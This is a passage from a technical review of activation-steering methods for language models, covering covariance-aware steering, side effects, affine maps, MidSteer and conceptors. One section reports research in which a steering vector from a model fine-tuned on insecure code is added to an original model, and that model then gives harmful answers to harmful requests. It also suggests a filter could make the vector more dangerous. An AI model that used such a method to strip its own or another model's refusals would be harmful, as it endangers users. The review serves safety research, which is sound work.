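The main comparison used three models and four benchmarks: AxBench's concepts, the Big Five personality traits, basic emotions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Contrastive Covariance Steering beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations. The results for Gemma-2-9B include two versions of the method, one with the same settings for every concept and one tuned for each:

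| Method | TruthfulQA | AxBench (0–2) | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompting | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Mean difference | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Leading principal components | 85.7 | 0.53 | 72.7 | 77.5 |
| Contrastive covariance, k = 32 and r = 1 | 89.3 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| Contrastive covariance, tuned | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

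On AxBench, the tuned version beat the best other steering method by 0.28 to 0.32 points, depending on the model. Prompting still scored higher on all three models, although it scored lower on the other three benchmarks. Some of the method's other wins were small, such as 83.1 against the runner-up's 82.9 on Llama's personality traits.

Tuning accounts for part of the lead. Xenos and colleagues tuned every method by cross-validation on the evaluation prompts, and their own method had two extra settings to tune. With those two settings held fixed, it still beat every other steering method in 10 of 12 combinations.

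They also measured the effect of the projection separately from that of the choice of centre. Projection raised the AxBench score of the ordinary mean difference by 0.28 to 0.36, and that of the displacement from μ_G by 0.17 to 0.19. Twenty-three people rated 296 of the replies, and their ratings put the study's five methods in the same order as the language model judge's ratings did.

The filtered vector also remained effective in long conversations. Over 20 turns with Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that were both fluent and on-concept fell from 93% to 80% with the filtered vector, from 91% to 71% with a system prompt, and from 36% to 10% with the mean difference, as the model got stuck in loops. This test used only five concepts.

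Covariance can improve a steering vector when used to choose which parts of δ to keep. Xenos and colleagues didn't test Σ⁻¹δ, so their experiments don't show whether it steers well. Spectral editing, another method in their comparison that uses second-order statistics, scored only 0.24 on AxBench with Gemma, barely above no steering.

### Measuring side effects

A strong enough vector can make a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence while ruining its answers. AxBench therefore rates each reply from 0 to 2 on concept expression C, relevance to the instruction I, and fluency F, and combines them with a harmonic mean:

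score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F).

The score is zero if any of the three is zero. A reply that fully expresses the concept but is only moderately relevant and fluent scores 1.2. Wu and colleagues found that, for every steering method, relevance fell steadily as strength increased.

A steered model can lose abilities even when its replies remain fluent and relevant. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, added tests of knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, strict instruction following, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. They compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma models. Activation steering could express the target concept more strongly than their main prompting method, but only with more side effects overall. Side effects generally grew with the strength of the intended effect. In languages other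 than English, the intended effect often remained, but fluency and relevance declined more than in English.

The measured harm from steering depends on which abilities are tested. In Raj's experiments, with a 3-point budget on the three selected benchmarks, the frozen vectors still lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by an average of 10.24 points. They also raised perplexity on ordinary text by 6.63%, meaning the models predicted it less well. The GSM8K estimates for individual vectors are rough because Raj used only 64 questions, and only 14 of 56 vectors showed a clear loss.

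Multiple-choice tests can also be a poor measure of the intended effect. In free-form answers rated from 0 to 4, sycophancy changed as expected, scoring 2.29 without steering, 1.35 with the vector subtracted and 2.77 with the vector added. For hallucination, adding the vector and subtracting it both raised the score, from 1.86 to about 2.08. Some steered Llama answers were still unfinished at the limit of 4,096 tokens.

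Control vectors help show whether an effect is specific to the concept. Raj compared δ with random vectors of the same length and with vectors computed after randomly swapping the labels within pairs. A third control used random vectors that disturbed the output on unrelated prompts as much as δ did. All three controls had almost no effect on the target behaviours.

### Forecasting side effects

Testing every behaviour after every intervention takes a lot of work. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) asked whether they could predict the side effects beforehand. They took 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, thoroughness and refusal, and computed a mean-difference vector for each. In each of three models, they steered along the 47 to 52 vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they were computed for, and had another model score every reply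 on all 67 behaviours.

Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant. Each vector changed about 22 to 33 other behaviours on average, with a median change of 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4. Random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. Many vectors made replies more elaborate or more terse, and this pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in the effects.

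Steering towards one concept can change another, and these side effects can differ depending on which of the two is steered. The cosine between the two steering vectors is the obvious predictor, but it is the same in both directions. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had effects of opposite sign, so a symmetric measure must get the sign of at least one effect wrong in those cases.

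Ong and colleagues instead represent the steered behaviour by its steering vector v and the affected behaviour by a linear probe p at a later layer. Between the two layers, they fit a linear map T that predicts later activations from earlier ones in ordinary, unsteered text. The forecast is

pᵀTv.

This uses a displacement for the behaviour being changed and a readout for the behaviour being measured, the same distinction that separates δ from Σ⁻¹δ. The table gives the average rank correlation between forecast and measured side effects for steering vectors whose effects were held out:

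| Forecast | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Cosine after whitening | 0.244 | 0.274 | 0.248 |
| Probe without the map | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Probe with the map | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |

These correlations are modest. Repeated measurements correlated with each other at 0.83 to 0.91, so most of the shortfall isn't due to noise. The forecasts were more useful for predicting the sign of a side effect. Among the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. How easily the affected behaviour changes in general was a better predictor of an effect's size than the forecasts were.

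The only direct test of covariance here is the comparison between the two cosines. Whitening improved predictions of the effects of mean-difference vectors on both Gemma models and made them slightly worse on Qwen. This doesn't show whether whitened or filtered vectors would have fewer side effects. Fitting T by ridge regression involves inverting a regularised covariance matrix, but Ong and colleagues didn't test how much that step contributes.

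### Emergent misalignment from a steering vector

Emergent misalignment was first found in fine-tuning, where training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) reproduced this with steering vectors. They fine-tuned a model on insecure code, ran it and the original on the same coding requests, and averaged the differences between their activations. They then added this mean difference to the original model's activations.

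The table gives the percentage of replies to StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, that were both harmful and coherent:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.00% | 19.81% | 23.32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.32% | 13.42% | 19.81% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.00% | 11.50% | 18.21% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.60% | 21.73% | 57.51% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.88% | 1.92% | 11.18% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.24% | 0.64% | 20.45% |

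On a second set of harmful requests, the steered models gave harmful and coherent replies 15–62% of the time. Vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports also raised this rate on Qwen3.5-27B. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the result.

The rate of harmful replies depended heavily on the steering strength, α. In a separate set of runs on Qwen3.5-27B, it rose from 0.32% at α = 1 to 37.38% at 2.5, then fell to 12.78% at 3 and zero at 5. The zero came from incoherent output, not a return to safe behavior, since only four of the 313 replies at α = 5 were coherent enough to count. If a safety test reports only the rate of harmful replies, readers could mistake a broken model for a harmless one.

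The benchmarks consist of direct requests for harmful help, so the results may largely reflect a loss of refusal. Earlier work on emergent misalignment distinguished it from an ordinary jailbreak partly because the fine-tuned models could still refuse such requests. Harmful answers to innocent questions would have been stronger evidence of broad misalignment.

The experiment doesn't test the effect of accounting for covariance either. Cao and colleagues used mean differences and found that projecting them onto about ten dimensions preserved most of the effect. They didn't whiten the mean differences or filter them against other concepts. Their mean difference contains everything that fine-tuning changed on average, including a tendency to insert code into unrelated answers. A filter might remove that tendency and leave the harmfulness, which would make the vector more dangerous.

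## Steering with matrices: affine maps and conceptors

Adding a vector moves every activation by the same amount. An affine map,

h → Ah + b,

moves each activation by an amount that depends on where it already is. LEACE is one such map. A matrix can also stretch or tilt the whole cloud of activations. The price is estimation, because in a layer with d dimensions b has d entries and A has d².

### Matching means and covariances

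Suppose activations follow N(0, 1) without the concept and N(2, 4) with it, where the second number is the variance. Adding 2 to the activations without the concept gives N(2, 1), which has the right mean but the wrong variance. Mapping each activation h to 2 + 2h gives N(2, 4). This map moves an activation of 1 to 4 but leaves −2 where it is, because −2 is two standard deviations below the mean in both classes.

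With more dimensions, write μ₀ and Σ₀ for the mean and covariance of the source class and μ₁ and Σ₁ for those of the target class. The map becomes

A = Σ₀^(−1/2) (Σ₀^(1/2) Σ₁ Σ₀^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₀^(−1/2), b = μ₁ − Aμ₀.

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) prove in *Representation Surgery* that no other affine map matches both the mean and the covariance with a smaller mean squared change. For Gaussian classes, this map is also the optimal transport map, meaning that it turns one distribution into the other with the smallest mean squared change of any map, affine or not. If only the means have to match, adding δ is the smallest edit, which is another argument for ordinary steering.

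When the two covariances are equal, A is the identity and the map is again a plain shift by δ, as *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) points out. This is the case in the two-dimensional example. If the positive class instead had the opposite correlation, with covariance [[2, −2], [−2, 4]], the matrix would be

A = (1/√5) [[3, −2], [−2, 3]].

An activation one unit to the right of the negative mean would then end up offset from the positive mean by (1.34, −0.89). The mean squared change would be 7.06, compared with 4 for the shift.

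*Steering by Influence* (2026) describes two methods, AcT and LinEAS, that instead fit a separate one-dimensional map for each coordinate. This takes only 2d numbers, but it can't change the correlations between coordinates. In the example just given, each coordinate has the same variance in both classes, so the coordinate-wise map would be a plain shift.

Xenos and colleagues tested a version of AcT, with mixed results. On Qwen3-8B it scored 0.58 on AxBench, compared with 0.41 for the mean difference. On emotions it scored lower than the mean difference on all three models (50–52 against 59–79). It edits several layers rather than one, so these scores don't isolate the effect of rescaling.

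Other methods split each class into clusters and transport one set of clusters to the other. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) examines how much of such a map's effect comes from the mean difference.

### Does matching the covariance help?

Singh and colleagues' map applies only to activations in the source class, so they first had to classify each activation. For gender, they trained a small neural network, which was 96.8% accurate. For toxicity, they assigned each activation to the class with the nearer mean.

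They first tried it on the short biographies that Belrose and colleagues used to test LEACE, mapping male biographies onto female ones and then training a new classifier to predict professions. The first number in each pair is the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier gets a profession right, and the second is its overall accuracy:

| Model | No edit | LEACE | Mean only | Mean and covariance |
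|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155 / 79.9% | 0.137 / 79.7% | 0.141 / 79.7% | 0.093 / 78.5% |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 / 67.6% | 0.093 / 67.0% | 0.094 / 67.0% | 0.070 / 66.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.143 / 78.6% | 0.133 / 79.5% | 0.139 / 79.7% | 0.085 / 78.3% |

Matching the covariance narrowed the gap on all three models and lowered accuracy by a little over one point. It also stopped biographies from clustering by gender. About 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender, as expected by chance.

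In a second experiment, on the sentiment of tweets in two dialects of American English, the two maps reduced bias about equally. Both also greatly reduced accuracy when dialect and sentiment were strongly associated. Accuracy fell to 63.5% when 95% of the tweets in one dialect were positive.

The third experiment steered GPT-2 Large away from toxic text by editing its last hidden layer at every generated token. The model generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. The most toxic continuation for each prompt scored 0.39 on average without steering, 0.33 after mean matching and 0.29 after matching the covariance too. Perplexity, measured with a larger model, rose from 24.7 without steering to 28.0 with mean matching and 30.7 with both matched. Neither map has a strength setting, so a longer shift along δ might have reduced toxicity as much as matching the covariance did,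 with the same loss of fluency. DExperts, an older method that requires fine-tuning, did better than both maps on both measures, with a toxicity of 0.21 and a perplexity of 27.2.

### Switching one concept for another

People often remove a behaviour by projecting out s, which is δ rescaled to length one:

h → h − (sᵀh)s.

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that this edit is a special case of LEACE, but only if activations have mean zero and identity covariance. Real activations don't meet these conditions, so the two edits differ on them.

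Subtracting twice as much, h − 2(sᵀh)s, reflects the activation and swaps the concept for its opposite. Gaintseva and colleagues derive LEACE-Switch, a version that accounts for covariance. It makes the smallest edit that reverses the sign of the covariance between activation and label, which is twice LEACE's edit. In the two-dimensional example, reflection turns (a, b) into (−a, b), and LEACE-Switch turns it into (b − a, b). Both swap the class means. But reflection also flips the correlation between the coordinates from 0.71 to −0.71, while LEACE-Switch keeps it, so each class lands exactly on the other. LEACE-Switch also changes the activations less, with a mean squared change of 8 instead of 12.

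A swap works in both directions, which is often unwanted. Someone who wants to turn horses into motorcycles probably doesn't want motorcycles to become horses. MidSteer drops the symmetry. Let c₁ be the covariance of the activations with a label marking horses, and c₂ the same for motorcycles. MidSteer finds the smallest affine edit after which the activations have covariance c₂ with the horse label:

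h → h + β(c₂ − c₁) · c₁ᵀΣ_tot⁻¹(h − μ) / (c₁ᵀΣ_tot⁻¹c₁).

The strength β is 1 in the theory. The fraction is a whitened probe that measures how horse-like the activation is, and the displacement c₂ − c₁ is added in proportion to it. Setting c₂ to zero gives LEACE.

Suppose that, in whitened coordinates centred on the overall mean, horses average (3, 0) and motorcycles (0, 3), and both are equally common. MidSteer turns (a, b) into (0, a + b), so the average horse becomes the average motorcycle, and the average motorcycle does not move. Reflection along the difference between the two concepts turns (a, b) into (b, a), which swaps them. MidSteer also affects anything that resembles a horse. If cows average (1, 0), they move to (0, 1) at β = 1 and to (−4, 5) at β = 5.

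### MidSteer on images and text

With the image generator SDXL, reflection, LEACE-Switch and MidSteer turned horses into motorcycles about equally well. When the prompt asked for a motorcycle, the pictures' motorcycle score fell from 70.7 to about 53 with reflection and LEACE-Switch, but stayed at 70.7 with MidSteer. Pictures of cows, an unrelated concept, changed more with reflection than with the other two methods, which changed them by nearly the same amount. So whitening seems to have protected cows, and the one-way formulation seems to have protected motorcycles.

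The language models received 80 kinds of prompt, such as a request for a short story about a horse. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B, with GPT-4o-mini rating how much each reply was about a concept from 0 to 10. The paired numbers are for horses and motorcycles:

| Method and strength | Horse prompts | Motorcycle prompts | Cow prompts, score for cows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 9.8 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 9.7 | 9.8 |
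| Reflection, β = 3 | 1.4 / 7.8 | 4.9 / 4.4 | 9.3 |
| LEACE-Switch, β = 3 | 1.9 / 7.5 | 5.3 / 3.4 | 9.7 |
| MidSteer, β = 1 | 9.7 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 9.8 | 9.7 |
| MidSteer, β = 3 | 0.1 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 9.8 | 9.7 |
| MidSteer, β = 5 | 0.1 / 9.6 | 0.0 / 9.8 | 7.8 |

MidSteer clearly gives the best switch at β = 3. At β = 1, the strength given by the theory, it does almost nothing. This is probably because the method edits only the output of the attention layers, so the word "horse" still reaches later layers through the rest of the residual stream. High strengths also affect related concepts, as the cow example suggests. When the team switched chihuahuas to muffins at β = 5, the dog score for replies to prompts about dogs fell from 9.7 to 3.7, and the muffin score was 3.1.

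Erasing a concept gives a more direct comparison between using covariance and ignoring it. On Qwen2.5-7B at β = 3, plain projection cut the horse score from 8.7 to 3.6 but also lowered the scores for five other concepts to between 3.9 and 5.1. LEACE cut the horse score to 0.6 and left the others at 8.3 or above. Covariance may not explain the whole difference, since plain projection also doesn't subtract the mean activation first, and tripling that error could do a lot of damage. On Llama 2, LEACE at the same strength reduced the scores for the other concepts to between 3.3 and 4.6.

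The safety results depend on the model. Gaintseva and colleagues switched toxicity to helpfulness using prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. On Llama 2, MidSteer at β = 5 lowered toxicity from 0.371 to 0.281 without reducing helpfulness. Reflection left toxicity at 0.380 and badly degraded replies on unrelated topics. On Qwen2.5-14B, MidSteer lowered toxicity the least, from 0.265 to 0.256, compared with 0.244 for LEACE-Switch and 0.239 for reflection. Reflection also cut helpfulness by more than half. In SDXL, switching violence to peace lowered the violence score from 99.6 to 6.0 with MidSteer and to 20.8 with reflection, though reflection scored slightly higher on peace (96.5 against 94.0).

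The team tested all three methods over the same range of strengths, which is reasonably fair, though β = 1 is a full switch for MidSteer while the other two need β = 2. To check general ability, the team measured how similar each method's answers to exam questions were to the unsteered model's answers. MidSteer's were more similar than reflection's, but the team didn't measure whether they were correct.

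### How a conceptor works

Herbert Jaeger invented conceptors to control recurrent neural networks. A conceptor keeps the directions in which a set of example activations is large and damps the rest, rather than moving activations towards a class mean.

The first step is to collect activations h that show the concept and compute their correlation matrix R, the average of hhᵀ. Despite the name, this involves no standardising, and usually no subtracting of the mean. The conceptor C is the matrix that reproduces the examples as well as possible while keeping its own entries small. It minimises

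average of ‖h − Ch‖² + α⁻²‖C‖²,

where ‖C‖² is the sum of C's squared entries. Setting the derivative to zero gives

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹.

Here α is the aperture, not a steering strength. Along a principal axis of R with eigenvalue λ, the conceptor multiplies the activation by a gain of

λ / (λ + α⁻²),

which lies between 0 and 1. A wide aperture lets nearly everything through, and a narrow one blocks nearly everything. For two axes with eigenvalues of 4 and 0.25, the gains are:

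| | Eigenvalue 4 | Eigenvalue 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptor, α = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Conceptor, α = 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Conceptor, α = 2 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Whitening | 0.50 | 2.00 |

A conceptor tends to damp low-variance directions most, whereas whitening amplifies them and shrinks high-variance ones. The conceptor's damping could be a problem for a concept like truth, which Ying and colleagues found in the low-variance directions of Llama's activations.

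The simplest way to steer is to replace h with βCh, where β makes up for the lost length. A gentler version mixes the two:

h → (1 − β)h + βCh.

With β = 0.4, the gains of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.92 and 0.68, and a component that the conceptor alone would remove completely keeps 60% of its size.

Flipping the sign of an activation also leaves a conceptor unchanged, since h and −h contribute the same hhᵀ. In the two-dimensional example, the class means are opposite and the covariances equal, so both classes have the same R and therefore the same conceptor at any given aperture, which cannot steer towards one class rather than the other. Activations in real networks are well away from the origin, which breaks this symmetry, but the example shows that a conceptor is a poor substitute for δ when the goal is to push a concept in one direction.

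### Combining conceptors

Conceptors come with operations named after those of Boolean logic:

NOT C = I − C

C₁ AND C₂ = (C₁⁻¹ + C₂⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

C₁ OR C₂ = NOT (NOT C₁ AND NOT C₂)

NOT keeps what the conceptor would have blocked. AND keeps directions that are strong in both sets of examples, while OR keeps those that are strong in either. If two conceptors share a principal axis on which their gains are 0.8 and 0.2, AND gives 0.19 and OR gives 0.81. These operations only loosely resemble logic, where "A and A" and "A or A" are both just A. Combining a gain of 0.8 with itself gives 0.67 under AND and 0.89 under OR. The formula for AND also needs inverses, which don't exist when there are fewer examples than dimensions, so software needs a workaround.

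### Conceptors and word tasks

*Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (Postmus and Abreu, 2024) was the first paper to use conceptors to steer language models. Postmus and Abreu gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, 100 prompts that each listed word pairs such as "hot: cold", and recorded the activation at the last token. They then gave the model a new word with no examples and tested whether steering could make it produce the antonym. Other tasks included translation and naming a country's capital.

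The main baseline added the average activation from the example prompts. A stronger one, mean-centring, first subtracted the average activation on ordinary text, which makes it much more like a mean difference:

| Task | Addition | Addition, mean-centred | Conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.5% | 31.2% | 52.1% |
| Capitalising | 93.2% | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| Country to capital | 32.0% | 63.9% | 81.6% |
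| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% | 59.0% |
| Present to past | 69.7% | 83.3% | 91.6% |

Steering with conceptors also worked better than simply adding a steering vector on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters. On three tasks that each combined two functions, joining two conceptors with AND worked better than averaging two steering vectors.

The table shows the best result found for each method, but at each layer the search covered 24 combinations of aperture and strength for conceptors and only eight strengths for addition. The larger search favours conceptors, though it's unlikely to explain leads of around 20 points. The bigger limitation is that Postmus and Abreu scored only the first token of each answer. A matrix that blocks everything unrelated to antonyms may work very well for producing one antonym but very badly for writing a paragraph.

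### Conceptors and longer text

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, tested longer replies from two Gemma 2 models. Their concepts were sentiment, political leaning and depression, each with 100 pairs of opposite sentences. They pooled both sides of each pair into one conceptor, so that the sentiment conceptor, for example, should make positive replies more positive and negative ones more negative. The score is the share of prompts on which steering moved the reply in the intended direction, according to an automatic classifier. On 500 prompts per concept, the results were:

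| Model and method | Sentiment | Politics | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, conceptor | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, best added vector | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, conceptor | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 9B, best added vector | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The advantage on sentiment is clear, and so is the one on politics in the larger model. The other three advantages are small, given that sampling error alone is about ±4 points.

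The baselines are weaker than they look. The one labelled "DiffMean" is the average over both poles minus the average over random sentences, not δ, so it contains little information about which pole is which. An appendix does test δ, on sentiment in the smaller model. Adding δ scored 0.64 on positive prompts and 0.16 on negative ones, while subtracting it scored 0.21 and 0.72. The conceptor scored 0.76 and 0.48. In practice, somebody would add δ to get positive text and subtract it to get negative text, which gives 0.64 and 0.72, an average of 0.68. That is higher than the conceptor's average of 0.62, which Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues call the best of the three because they count adding and subtracting δ as separate methods.

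The tuning was also unequal. For each layer, the team tried 63 combinations (nine apertures with seven settings of strength and mixing rule), but only four strengths for each added vector, and picked the best using 50 prompts. If no setting had any effect and the results were independent, the best of 63 would average about 0.67 by luck, and the best of four about 0.57. The reported layer-by-layer lead, 0.70–0.82 against 0.50–0.62 on the smaller model, is therefore much less convincing than the results on 500 new prompts.

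To assess text quality, the team counted a setting as degenerate if its replies averaged more than twice the normal length, which usually meant the model was stuck repeating itself. This happened with 58% of settings when adding the plain average, 30% with their DiffMean, 38% with full replacement by a conceptor and 13% with the gentler mixture. The mixture seems safer, but it steered less, with a median sentiment score of 0.40 compared with 0.52 for replacement. Reply length doesn't measure factual accuracy or reasoning, and the team didn't test either.

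They also tried the Boolean operations, using multiple-choice questions about what the model would prefer. Combining "abortion" with NOT "LGBTQ rights" raised the probability of answers about abortion alone from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered that of answers about LGBTQ rights alone from 0.31 to 0.22. Combining the two topics with AND raised the probability of answers involving both from 0.29 to 0.34. These are modest shifts in the right direction. They did not compare these operations with the obvious alternative of adding one steering vector and subtracting another.

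A conceptor's average gain, called its quota, can help choose a layer without training a probe at each one, which may be useful even to people who steer with vectors. Across layers, the quota correlated with probe AUROC at 0.71 to 0.96 in 16 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation was close to zero in the other two, both on a depression dataset where probes barely beat chance at any layer.

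### What a matrix costs

A full conceptor for a 4,096-dimensional layer takes 67 megabytes in 32-bit numbers, and one for an 8,192-dimensional layer takes 268 megabytes. Each concept needs a separate conceptor at every steered layer, whereas a steering vector takes only a few kilobytes. Computing a conceptor takes only about 30 seconds per concept on Gemma 2 9B. MidSteer takes much less storage, because its matrix for a single pair of concepts is the identity plus the outer product of two vectors. It requires a good estimate of the total covariance, but only once per model. Gaintseva and colleagues used 50,000 general prompts for this estimate and found that results on Llama 2 changed little beyond 5,000.

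Steering with a matrix need not slow the model down. MidSteer edits the output of an attention layer, so one can multiply the matrix into that layer's weights in advance. Postmus and Abreu similarly propose merging conceptors into the weights that read from the residual stream. This would not reproduce their method exactly, because later layers would still receive the unedited stream.

Small training sets are a particular problem for conceptors. Two hundred sentences span at most 200 of the 2,304 dimensions in Gemma 2 2B, and the gain is zero in every direction outside that span. Full replacement therefore deletes whatever the model was representing in those directions, including features unrelated to the concept. With an aperture of 10, the gains on Gemma added up to more than 196 out of a possible 200, so the "soft" projection was nearly a hard projection onto the span of the training sentences.

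The right aperture also depends on the scale of the activations, because doubling every activation has the same effect on the gains as doubling the aperture. A value that works at one layer may therefore block nearly everything at another. Postmus and Abreu got the best results on GPT-J at α = 0.05, where a direction with an eigenvalue of 400 has a gain of one half. On GPT-NeoX the best value ranged from 0.0125 to 0.1, depending on the task.
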